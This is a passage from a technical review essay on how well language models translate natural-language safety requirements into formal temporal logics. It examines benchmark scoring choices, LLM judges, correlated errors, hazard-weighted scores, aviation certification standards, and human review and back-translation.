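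Neither total is 24.4%, and the paper's averages for the three prompt styles (32%, 32% and 46%) are all higher. The better estimate is that about half of the readable formulas were right.

A duplicated set of records with mismatched names may explain many of the missing comparisons better than an inability to write LTL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash account for 94% of the missing comparisons. For these two models, each combination of prompt and examples has between 762 and 875 outputs, although there were only 447 sentences. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, wrote valid syntax at least about 90% of the time.

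The choice of denominator changes the ranking. In the reported figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 20% and 33%, mostly below GPT-4o mini. Excluding the outputs that NuSMV could not compare raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score to 65%, the highest in the detailed counts. The paper's summary of best results lists 72% for Claude 3 Sonnet with the Python prompt, but the highest figure reported in its detailed results is 63.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

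The advantage of the Python prompt also looks smaller on inspection. Its average was 46%, against 32% for the other two styles, but the averages cover different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash had only the Python prompt, and the GPT models never had it. Two models had all three:

| Share of comparable outputs that were equivalent | Minimal | Detailed | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 57% | 63% |
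| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 45% | 47% |

Python helped Claude and made little difference to Gemini.

### The 56 security requirements

Danso and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on 56 security requirements covering topics such as login sessions and access control, and on 56 sentences drawn at random from the *Little Tricky Logic* material for comparison. The published percentages for the security requirements are consistent with a total of 32 outputs, not 56, so NuSMV apparently could not compare the other 24. The percentages for the *Little Tricky Logic* sentences are consistent with totals of 52 to 54.

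| Prompt | Security: share of compared outputs | Security: share of all 56 | General: share of compared outputs | General: share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples | 38% | 21% | 54% | 50% |
| No examples | 53% | 30% | 46% | 45% |
| Self-revision | 59% | 34% | 51% | 48% |

The security requirements look easier than the general sentences with two of the three prompts when only compared outputs are counted, but they are harder with every prompt when all 56 are counted. The model had received the list of propositions for these results. Without the list, 40% to 47% of the compared security outputs were equivalent after the researchers matched the names by hand.

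Both denominators are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. To measure how much work the translator saves, it makes sense to count every requirement, because an unreadable formula saves none. The risk of undetected errors is better measured on the readable formulas alone, since a checker cannot run the others. On the security set, at least 41% of the readable formulas were wrong by the test's standard.

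The security requirements come from VERIFY, a collection that Quansah and Bonnah also used. In Quansah and Bonnah's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference in 9% of cases without examples and 15% with five examples. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher, at 21–34% of all 56 requirements, but Danso and colleagues had lightly edited the sentences and selected one subject area, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model.

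### When a match depends on the test's conventions

*ReasonSTL* reports two automatic scores for translations into signal temporal logic. *Format accuracy* compares only the structure of the model's formula and the reference formula, with signals, time limits and thresholds replaced by blanks. *Formula accuracy* requires those details to match too. It ignores the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", but it doesn't test logical equivalence. People then judged 100 randomly chosen English cases for each of three models, accepting different names and equivalent formulas if the meaning was right.

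| Model | Format accuracy | Formula accuracy | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasonSTL*'s 4-billion-parameter translator | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 33% | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 26% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 22% | not tested |

The small translator is twice as good as Claude Opus 4.7 by formula accuracy, but the two are level by human judgement. The small model had trained on the benchmark's data and so had learned its names and preferred ways of writing a formula, while Claude was given only instructions and a few examples. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points in each direction, far too small to explain Claude's rise from 26% by formula accuracy to 53% by human judgement.

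Claude scored only 28% even on format accuracy, the more lenient automatic score. Format accuracy ignores differences in names and numbers, so they can't account for the gap. Many of the outputs that people accepted must have had their operators arranged differently.

The matcher can also be too loose, because it treats two thresholds as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1, whatever the unit. A difference of this size is negligible for an altitude in metres, but the benchmark also includes the pH of water, where limits of 8.50 and 8.55 would count as the same.

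Scoring by logical equivalence doesn't penalize models for writing an equivalent formula differently, but the score still depends on whether the reference formula matches the English sentence. Bayat and colleagues generated 897 formulas at random, added 578 rewritten versions, and used fixed rules to translate each into stiff but literal English. Three language models paraphrased the translations, and the models under test had to recover a formula equivalent to the original.

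| Model | No examples | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

These models are among the most recent in the published tests. The formulas are random combinations of up to 80 operators and propositions, so few resemble a requirement an engineer would write. The models succeeded less often as the formulas grew more complex.

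Before arriving at these figures, Bayat and colleagues reviewed every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. Average success rose by 9.3 points without examples and 10.7 with them, so a sizeable part of the apparent model error was error in the test. The review could hardly have lowered the scores, because it covered only paraphrases on which every model had failed. It would have missed any faulty paraphrase that one model happened to translate as intended, and that paraphrase would still have counted against the others.

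### Using a language model as the judge

A judge model can accept a different name or an unusual wording without a fixed rule for each case. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) used one in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* to assess formulas in a logic about what agents can achieve. In this logic, ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F `at_base` means that the drone has a strategy that will eventually bring it to base, whatever the other agents do. Two experts wrote 1,100 requirements with reference formulas, and 218 of these pairs formed the test set.

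An output counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if the judge approved it. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% without examples. Only 21.3% of its outputs matched the reference exactly, and the judge approved another 48.1%.

Aruta and colleagues defend using the judge instead of testing equivalence. They argue that the names in each formula come from the sentence, so there is no common system model on which to compare two formulas, and a faithful output may use a different name for the same condition. Testing equivalence in this logic can also take a lot of computation.

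An equivalence test is still possible, though the point about names is sound. Two formulas are equivalent if they agree in every possible model, so the test requires matching names but no particular system. Danso and colleagues got matching names by supplying a list or aligning them by hand. A judge could align the names instead, and a solver could then check equivalence. For LTL, where solvers handle short formulas quickly, this would limit the judge's mistakes to names.

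Two experts labelled 599 outputs to test how reliable the judges were. They disagreed on three, and settled two of those by discussion. The table compares six judges' labels with the 598 agreed labels. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance: κ = (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the observed agreement and b is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | κ |
|---|---|---|
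| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample deliberately included many outputs on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary outputs would be higher. Still, the judges differ enough to change a main result. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's translations scored 85.6% when Llama judged them and 63.4% when GPT-5.4 judged them itself.

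Aruta and colleagues conclude that the models that are best at translating requirements are the worst at judging translations. They tested only six judges with one prompt, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and Gemma, an older and smaller model, also judged badly. They attribute the problem to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejecting outputs over differences in names, such as `patient_discharged` where the reference had `discharged`, although the instructions told the models to accept such names. In 186 audited cases where both GPT models rejected an output that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times.

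In the other 26 cases, Llama had approved a wrong formula. These are the serious mistakes for safety requirements, and a single agreement rate doesn't separate them from unnecessary rejections. The experts also accepted new names, but a model checker cannot use `patient_discharged` if the system's signal is called `discharged` until somebody connects the two. The 85.6% is therefore closer to a measure of correct structure than to the share of formulas ready for use.

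The same test was unusually strict on ambiguous sentences. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can guarantee this alone or that the rovers can guarantee it together. The reference contains both formulas, and an output with only one of them counts as wrong. A lenient scorer like those described in the previous section would accept either one.

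A judge also has to understand the logic. Danso and colleagues asked models whether given traces satisfied given formulas. With the minimal prompt, the models were right on 56% of satisfying traces and 59% of violating ones, barely better than guessing. With the Python prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 98% to 100% of the time. The best score for judging whether a formula was syntactically valid was 84%, though a parser can do this perfectly.

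### What a judge's rejections mean when errors are rare

No program can decide in every case whether two Lean statements are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove equivalence automatically for 183 pairs of accepted statements, each pair translated from the same sentence, and succeeded for 113. The other 70 pairs may or may not be equivalent. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, counting a statement as faithful if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

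Human reviewers mostly agreed with the judges. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 statements that both judges had accepted. Three reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but the judges had rejected, and a majority confirmed 54 as wrong. The judges were more reliable when they accepted a statement than when they rejected one.

How much a rejection means also depends on how many errors there are to find. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the judge misses, and f the share of good outputs that it falsely rejects. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

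e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

The table works this out for 1,000 outputs and a judge that misses 10% of errors and rejects 10% of good outputs.

| | 30% of outputs wrong | 2% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 270 | 18 |
| Good outputs rejected | 70 | 98 |
| Rejections that are real errors | 79% | 16% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 2 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 66% | 88% |
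| True accuracy | 70% | 98% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but when errors are rare, there are so many good outputs that even a low false-rejection rate produces more false rejections than there are real errors. This judge would score a perfect translator at only 90%, so its scores are of little use for assessing translators whose true accuracy is above 90%.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They had GPT-5.2 grade statements by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83.3% of the 227 statements from each, compared with 20.7% of its own one-attempt translations. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling statements, but a later review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. The review attributed most of the others to GPT-5.2's grading, and the rest to flawed textbook statements or a mixture of both.

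Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did that review, so Opus was partly reviewing its own work. On rejected statements that people had already labelled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's version of a statement and rejected the other's, but Lean proved the two equivalent.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In one textbook statement, a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The Lean version is false, though it looks like a direct translation, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. A set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the three human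 reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

A judge's mistakes don't change how systems rank if the judge makes them equally often for every system, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In the test by Aruta and colleagues, mistakes were more common for some systems than for others. The small models had trained on other requirements from the same collection, and their outputs matched the text of the reference more often, so strict judges were less likely to reject them. The best small model led GPT-5.4 by about five points when scores were averaged over all six judges, but the two were level when Llama was the only judge.

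A project that uses a judge therefore needs people to check a sample of both its rejections and its acceptances. Checking the rejections shows how far the judge understates accuracy, and checking the acceptances can find errors it missed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed only rejections for the two newest translators, so the true error rates of those translators are still unknown.

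## Why a high score per sentence does not make a reliable specification

A controller for a landing gear or a dialysis machine has dozens or hundreds of safety requirements, and one wrong formula among them can let a dangerous fault through verification. A project therefore needs the whole set to be right. If a translator gets each requirement right with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all n requirements right with probability aⁿ. For 100 requirements this gives:

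| Accuracy per sentence | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 17 | about 1 in 120 million |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

GPT 5.2 scored 83% on single attempts in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the highest of the six models tested. Even with 99% accuracy per sentence, the set would more likely than not contain a mistake.

Their results show the effect with only 15 requirements. Four of the six models failed all five attempts at one requirement, and the other two failed all five attempts at two requirements. So no model could have produced a fully correct set, even if an expert had picked the best of its five formulas for each requirement.

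A flawless set is even rarer when some requirements are harder than others. Single attempts succeeded 75% of the time on average, and a translator with a 75% chance on every requirement would get all 15 right 1.3% of the time. But the models' average success rate ranged from 100% on two requirements to 17% on Req 6, which covers manual override. A translator with those success rates would get all 15 right only 0.3% of the time, because easy requirements cannot make up for a likely failure on a hard one.

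### Errors with a common cause

Errors in a real document are unlikely to be independent, because phrases and signal names repeat. A translator that gets "unless" wrong once will probably get it wrong again, and a wrong link for `tank_pressure_high` makes every formula that uses the signal wrong. The table shows four ways errors could be distributed across 100 requirements at 95% accuracy per sentence.

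| Pattern of errors | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Average number of errors when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 20 groups of five, each all right or all wrong | 5 | 36% | 7.8 |
| All 100 right or all 100 wrong | 5 | 95% | 100 |
| The same five requirements always wrong | 5 | 0% | 5 |

When errors share a cause, a flawless set is usually more likely than if the errors were independent, but a flawed set also contains more errors. The last row is the exception, because the model misreads a phrase that appears in five requirements every time.

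Errors with a shared cause are a particular problem when requirements back each other up. Suppose an alarm and an automatic shut-off both protect a tank, and either formula, if correct, would expose a controller that ignores high pressure. If each formula is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If both are wrong only when `tank_pressure_high` points to the wrong sensor, they are both wrong 5% of the time, 20 times as often. A shared error is easy to repair, though, because correcting one glossary entry fixes every formula that uses it.

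### What a small test can support

A translator that makes no mistakes on a small test may still have a high error rate. If its error rate is e, it gets n requirements in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 requirements, the limit is 18%. A translator with that error rate would still pass such a test one time in 20.

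| Requirements tested without a failure | Highest error rate still plausible | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Newcomb and Ochoa |
| 19 | 15% | GE Aerospace's landing-gear test |
| 112 | 2.6% | the spacecraft requirements |
| 299 | 1.0% | – |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | – |

The translators in all three of these tests did fail on some requirements, so the limits that apply to them are higher.

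The calculation also assumes that the test requirements are a random sample of those the project will contain, and that the results are independent. Newcomb and Ochoa chose their requirements for variety, from seven documents, so they don't represent any particular project. Each model wrote 75 formulas, but if a model repeats one misreading five times, those errors are not independent. Larger tests built from templates have the same problem. The VLTL-Bench sentences come from 43 templates, and if a translator treats all sentences from one template alike, even a perfect score on thousands of them only rules out error rates above about 7%.

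### Two translators with the same accuracy

A radiotherapy machine might have 100 requirements, of which 80 concern text on its display and 20 concern interlocks, which block dangerous actions such as switching on the beam while the door is open. Translator A gets five display requirements wrong, and translator B gets five interlock requirements wrong. Both are 95% accurate, but only B's errors could lead to someone being irradiated by accident.

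A score weighted by hazard separates them:

S = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if formula i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the weight wᵢ reflects how much harm could follow if a wrong formula hid a fault. With a weight of 1 for each display requirement, the scores are:

| Weight of each interlock requirement | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 82.1% |
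| 100 | 99.8% | 76.0% |

The weights are judgements. The logic doesn't determine whether an interlock matters 10 or 100 times as much as a line of text, and a vendor could choose weights that make its product look better. But plain accuracy also relies on a judgement, because it sets every weight to 1, which is much worse for this machine than either 10 or 100.

Projects already make such judgements. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on aircraft software from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the severity of a function's possible failures determines how rigorously its software must be developed. These levels of rigour are a reasonable starting point for weights, but they are coarse because two requirements for the same function can differ greatly in importance.

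The choice of weights sometimes decides which translator scores higher. Suppose a third translator makes a single error, in an interlock. It scores better than A if an interlock weighs less than five times as much as a display requirement, and worse if it weighs more. Researchers can avoid having to choose weights by publishing the number of errors in each severity class, so that readers can apply their own. These counts are also harder to misread than a weighted score. With interlocks weighted at 100, the third translator would score 95%, which sounds good even though one of its interlock formulas is wrong.

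### Which errors come to light during verification

The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone notices it. If an infusion pump must stop within two seconds of detecting air in the line, a formula with a one-second limit can raise a false alarm about a pump that meets the requirement, while one with a 20-second limit lets a pump that stops too late pass unnoticed.

For assumptions, the pattern is reversed:

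| Error | In a formula the system must satisfy | In an assumption about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong | False alarm about acceptable behaviour | Hidden: the checker skips runs that can happen |
| Too weak | Hidden: the checker accepts faulty behaviour | False alarm about a run that cannot happen |

Contradictory assumptions are the extreme case of hidden assumptions, and they can arise even when every sentence is translated correctly. Suppose the pump's documentation has a chapter on normal operation, which assumes that mains power never fails, and a chapter on battery operation, which assumes that it fails at some point. If m means that mains power is on, the correct formulas are G m and F ¬m. Accuracy per sentence is 100%, but the formulas contradict each other, so a checker that assumes both will prove that the pump never gives an overdose and also that it always does.

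A partial contradiction is harder to spot. For example, an aircraft specification might assume that the crew open a vent whenever there is smoke, and also that the vent stays shut above 10,000 feet. Many traces satisfy both assumptions, so they look consistent. But none of those traces has smoke above 10,000 feet, so every requirement about that emergency passes without being tested.

Debugging changes the mix of errors. Suppose 100 formulas state requirements on the system, and ten are wrong, five too strong and five too weak. If engineers investigate the false alarms and correct the five strong formulas, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but verification won't reveal any of the remaining errors. A newly translated set with the same 95% accuracy would probably contain some errors that verification could reveal.

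A faulty program can fail verification even when the formula is wrong, because the formula may impose a condition that isn't in the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tests for this with a benchmark of 1,403 C programs, 903 of them faulty. The researchers ran each faulty program on up to 40 test cases, checking the generated specification during each run, and counted how many incorrect runs it let through and how many correct runs it stopped. A specification that lets too many incorrect runs through counts as wrong, even if the verifier correctly rejected the program.

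### SpecVerify on nine aircraft systems

A score for the whole verification process can also reflect something other than how well the model translates requirements. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tested SpecVerify on 58 requirements for nine Lockheed Martin aircraft systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, received each requirement with the aircraft system's C code. It wrote a semi-formal version of the requirement and turned that into assertions, which are conditions that must hold when the program reaches them. The program verifier ESBMC then searched program runs of limited length for one that breaks an assertion.

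The study compared SpecVerify with CoCoSim, NASA's verification tool, for which people had prepared the formal requirements by hand. It also tested SpecVerify with an OpenAI model that it calls both "ChatGPT 4.0" and "ChatGPT 4o1".

| | SpecVerify with Claude | SpecVerify with ChatGPT | CoCoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements verified, of 58 | 27 (46.5%) | 15 (25.9%) | 27 (46.5%) |
| The same without the training system, of 45 | 14 (31%) | 2 (4%) | 14 (31%) |
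| False positives | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| False negatives | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The second row leaves out a finite-state machine whose 13 requirements served as training cases for all the tools. Every tool succeeded on all 13, but none verified any requirement for the neural network or for the system that controls the aircraft's moving surfaces. An average over 58 requirements does not show how much success depends on the system.

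The 46.5% is the share of requirements for which verification reached a result, not a measure of translation accuracy. For most of the rest, the verifier ran out of time or could not search deeply enough. Even by combining the results of all the tools, the researchers could establish the truth for only 29 requirements, of which 12 hold and 17 have a counterexample.

In translation, 46 of Claude's 58 outputs (79%) were logically equivalent to the manual versions, based on a comparison by hand. Four of the other 12 outputs apparently had no manual version, because the NASA team could not express those requirements in LTL. Without these four, the figure is 46 of 54, or 85%.

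The remaining differences include several that are hard to blame on Claude:

- Two were misunderstandings. In the case that the study describes, the documentation defined a fault as any difference between three redundant signals. The actual system takes a majority vote and blames the signal that disagrees. Claude followed the faulty definition.
- Two lacked an assumption. For an airspeed monitor, the NASA team had added the assumption that the aircraft's weight is above zero, which the documentation does not state.
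- Two were swapped, so that the assertion for one requirement appeared under the other.

If a model swaps the assertions for two requirements, scoring each sentence separately counts two errors, but the full set of assertions still specifies the right behaviour. The swap causes harm when one of those assertions fails and the engineer investigates the wrong requirement.

Translation only partly explains Claude's lower number of false positives. Wang and colleagues credit the verifier ESBMC, which reproduces the rounding errors of real computer arithmetic, whereas CoCoSim calculated with exact fractions. In one system, the program picks the middle of three signals by choosing the one closest to their average. If one signal is extremely large, rounding makes the other two look equally close, and the program can pick the wrong one. ESBMC found this fault and CoCoSim missed it. All six of CoCoSim's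 false negatives seem to come from its approximation of sines and cosines. But the translator also matters, since ChatGPT's translations, checked with the same verifier, produced eight false positives and 23 assertions that did not work at all.

The study also found a hidden error in the earlier human work. In a requirement about a control loop, someone had connected a constant 0 where the logic needed "+1", apparently in a counter. As a result, CoCoSim did not check cases in which the input exceeded 50 and could have missed violations. SpecVerify links variables automatically, which avoided this error.

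### The requirements missing from a 77.8% score

Some sentences never reach the translation step. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline they built at the Politecnico di Milano, which starts from a free-form description of robots working with people. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 2026, extracts the requirements, filters out those that the formal model cannot express, and then translates the rest into queries for UPPAAL, a tool that simulates many runs to estimate how likely an event is within a time limit.

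The pipeline's headline accuracy is 77.8% over three scenarios. That figure covers only the last stage, because the researchers tested each stage separately on correct input they had prepared by hand.

| Stage | Correct input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three descriptions, with 71 requirements by the researchers' count | 43 requirements found at least in part, 28 missed |
| Filtering | The 71 requirements, 52 of them verifiable | 49 of the 52 kept, and 14 of the other 19 removed |
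| Translation | The 52 verifiable requirements, which need 72 queries | 56 of the 72 queries correct |

Testing the stages separately shows where errors arise, but an engineer would run them in sequence. If each stage did equally well on the previous stage's output, the share of verifiable requirements that ended up with a correct query would be about

43/71 × 49/52 × 56/72 ≈ 44%

That is about 23 of the 52, counting partly extracted requirements as found. The estimate is rough because one requirement can need several queries and the errors may not be independent.

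At the extraction stage, 81.8% of the 55 requirements the model extracted matched a real one fully or partly. Requirements it missed are not among the 55, so omissions cannot lower this score. The model often left out conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantees that a task finishes, and ways of detecting failure. In the scenario where a user guides a transport robot, it missed 15 of 26 requirements, including those about battery charge and human fatigue. It also invented plausible rules, such as a safe following distance, which are not counted in the 77.8% either.

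Even the 77.8% depends heavily on one scenario. Only 25 queries matched the reference text exactly. The same Gemini model, acting as judge, approved another 31, and 25 of those came from the factory scenario, where it approved every query it assessed. Many of these factory queries checked whether the robot's control program had marked an action as complete, whereas the reference checked the robot's position. The two checks are equivalent only if the program never marks an action complete too early. If the judge was wrong about all 25 factory queries, accuracy would fall by 35 points, to 43%.

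### What aviation standards ask of requirements and tools

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets objectives rather than accuracy rates. EASA accepts it as a way to show compliance if the developer satisfies every objective for the software's level. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for checking high-level requirements, including that they comply with the system requirements and are accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable. According to AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews*, the wording on accuracy applies to "each high-level requirement". If 95 of 100 requirements are accurate, the other five therefore fail the objective. Consistency is a property of the whole set, so scoring sentences individually cannot establish it.

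DO-178C has a supplement for formal methods, DO-333. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) quotes a draft that requires developers to show that a formalized requirement is a "conservative representation" of the informal one. Anything proved about a conservative representation must also hold for the original. For a requirement on the system, this permits a formula that is too strong but not one that is too weak, whereas plain accuracy counts each as one error.

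An accurate formula can still express the wrong requirement, as the definition of a signal fault in the SpecVerify test did. Translation accuracy is not evidence that a requirement is right, because the reference formula is normally based on the English requirement as written. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the earlier stage of validating requirements, which means establishing that they are the right ones. It recommends practices for this and for verifying that the design implements the requirements. In the United States, the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognizes the previous edition, ARP4754A, as an acceptable method.

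Tools come under another supplement, DO-330. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by a user group, a tool needs formal qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output independently. The strictest of the five qualification levels, TQL-1, has 76 objectives and applies to tools that could introduce errors into the most critical software. The lightest, TQL-5, has 14 and applies to tools that can only fail to detect errors.

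By this logic, a translator whose formulas serve only to check software would probably fall under one of the two lightest levels. The translator could need TQL-1 if developers wrote the software from its formulas. At TQL-5, assessors treat the tool as a black box, so a language model's obscure workings are not in themselves an obstacle. Defining what the tool can reliably do is harder. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verifier used in SpecVerify, explains that DO-330 calls for a document specifying a tool's intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage. An accuracy of 95% does not show which sentences a translator can be trusted to handle. The survey adds that each release that changes a tool's capabilities may require a new qualification, which would burden anyone relying on a language model that its vendor updates often.

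Regulators are applying the same principle to AI. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposed that AI tools may not need qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, EASA proposed qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an aviation standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983, as planned for the end of 2026. It also lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

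EASA allows developers to propose alternatives to DO-178C that ensure equivalent safety, so a developer could try a statistical argument. To be 95% confident that a set of 100 requirements has at least a 95% chance of containing no errors, they would need to test about 5,800 representative requirements with no failures, assuming errors are independent. The largest collections of real requirements described above have a few hundred at most.

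The remaining option is independent review of every formula, which would also remove the need to qualify the translator. Reviewers would then have to show that each formula is conservative, and Joyce noted that it was "not entirely clear" how they could acceptably do so.

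## What checking a translation can and cannot catch

Engineers can reduce the risk from a few errors per hundred requirements by checking a translator's formulas before relying on them. With 95% accuracy per sentence, and again assuming independent errors, a set of 100 translated requirements has a 0.6% chance of containing no errors. If a check catches nine errors in ten and engineers correct them, that chance rises to 61%. A second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise it to 95%.

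The second check helps that much only if it finds errors the first one misses. Often it doesn't, because whatever led the model to write a wrong formula can also lead a reader or another model to accept it. So the kinds of error a check misses matter as much as how many it misses.

### Human review

The simplest check is for an engineer to read the formula and compare it with the sentence. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can judge what a formula allows. Its 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They first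 answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned extra money for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The mistakes also tended to be dangerous ones, because participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan. An engineer who reviews a requirement this way would approve any formula that allows the intended behaviour, including every formula that is too weak. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the survey data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found a similar bias. People had more trouble recognising that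 a trace violates a formula than that it satisfies one.

Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore not reveal their mistakes. Participants saw specifications as formulas, decision trees or indented English text. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did.

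Reviewing a translation is probably easier than this task, which required participants to think through the game as well as the formula. Most of them also had no training in logic. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy was 65%, which would still leave many errors in a set of safety requirements.

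Human review can also inflate reported accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 formulas are correct, and a reviewer approves all 90 and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. A study that counts approved formulas as correct would report 95% accuracy.

Reviewers may do better if they see what a rule allows instead of the rule itself. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied rules for who may access data in cloud systems in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*. Their tool computes which requests a set of rules allows, and a language model turns the result into a simpler, readable description. With these descriptions, people's accuracy in reviewing rule changes rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest task. But access rules have no temporal operators, so the gain may be smaller for requirements about behaviour over time.

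### Back-translation

Back-translation turns a formula back into ordinary language so that the engineer can compare two English sentences. It works well when the paraphrase is exact. If the model wrote G(p → F v) for the valve requirement, the valve in an exact paraphrase opens "then or at some later step", and the engineer will notice that in the original it opens "at the next step".

The table shows three wrong formulas that a language model could easily paraphrase in a way that hides the error. The last column gives a paraphrase that a program could produce with fixed rules. As before, p means high pressure and v means an open valve.

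| Requirement | Wrong formula | Possible paraphrase by a model | Paraphrase by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve may be open only if the pressure is high. | G(p → v) | The valve is open only when the pressure is high. | At every step, if the pressure is high, the valve is open. |
| Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step. | p → X v | If the pressure is high, the valve is open at the next step. | If the pressure is high at the first step, the valve is open at the second. |
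| The valve shall stay shut until the pressure is high. | ¬v U p | The valve stays shut until the pressure is high. | At some step the pressure is high, and the valve is shut at every earlier step. |

In the first row, the model reversed the implication when it wrote the formula and again when it paraphrased the formula, so the paraphrase matches the requirement but the formula doesn't. This is a realistic risk because a model that confuses "if" with "only if" when writing a formula may also confuse them when paraphrasing it.

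The other two paraphrases are ambiguous. "If the pressure is high" can describe a single moment or a general rule, so the reader doesn't notice the missing "always". In English, "until" leaves open whether the pressure must ever become high, but the formula requires it. A study that scored formulas by comparing paraphrases would count all three as correct.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang and colleagues measured how well back-translation separates right from wrong formulas. GPT-5.2 paraphrased each formula, with instructions to keep every proposition and time limit and to add nothing. GPT-5.4 then rated how well the paraphrase matched the original sentence. In random pairs of one right and one wrong translation, the wrong one got the worse rating 63% of the time for signal temporal logic and 69% for LTL. Guessing would give 50%. A judge that compared the formula directly with the sentence scored 63%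 and 65%, so the paraphrase added little.

These figures may understate how useful back-translation is, because 114 sentences in the test data appear with conflicting reference formulas. No check that uses only the sentence and the formula could score perfectly on those.

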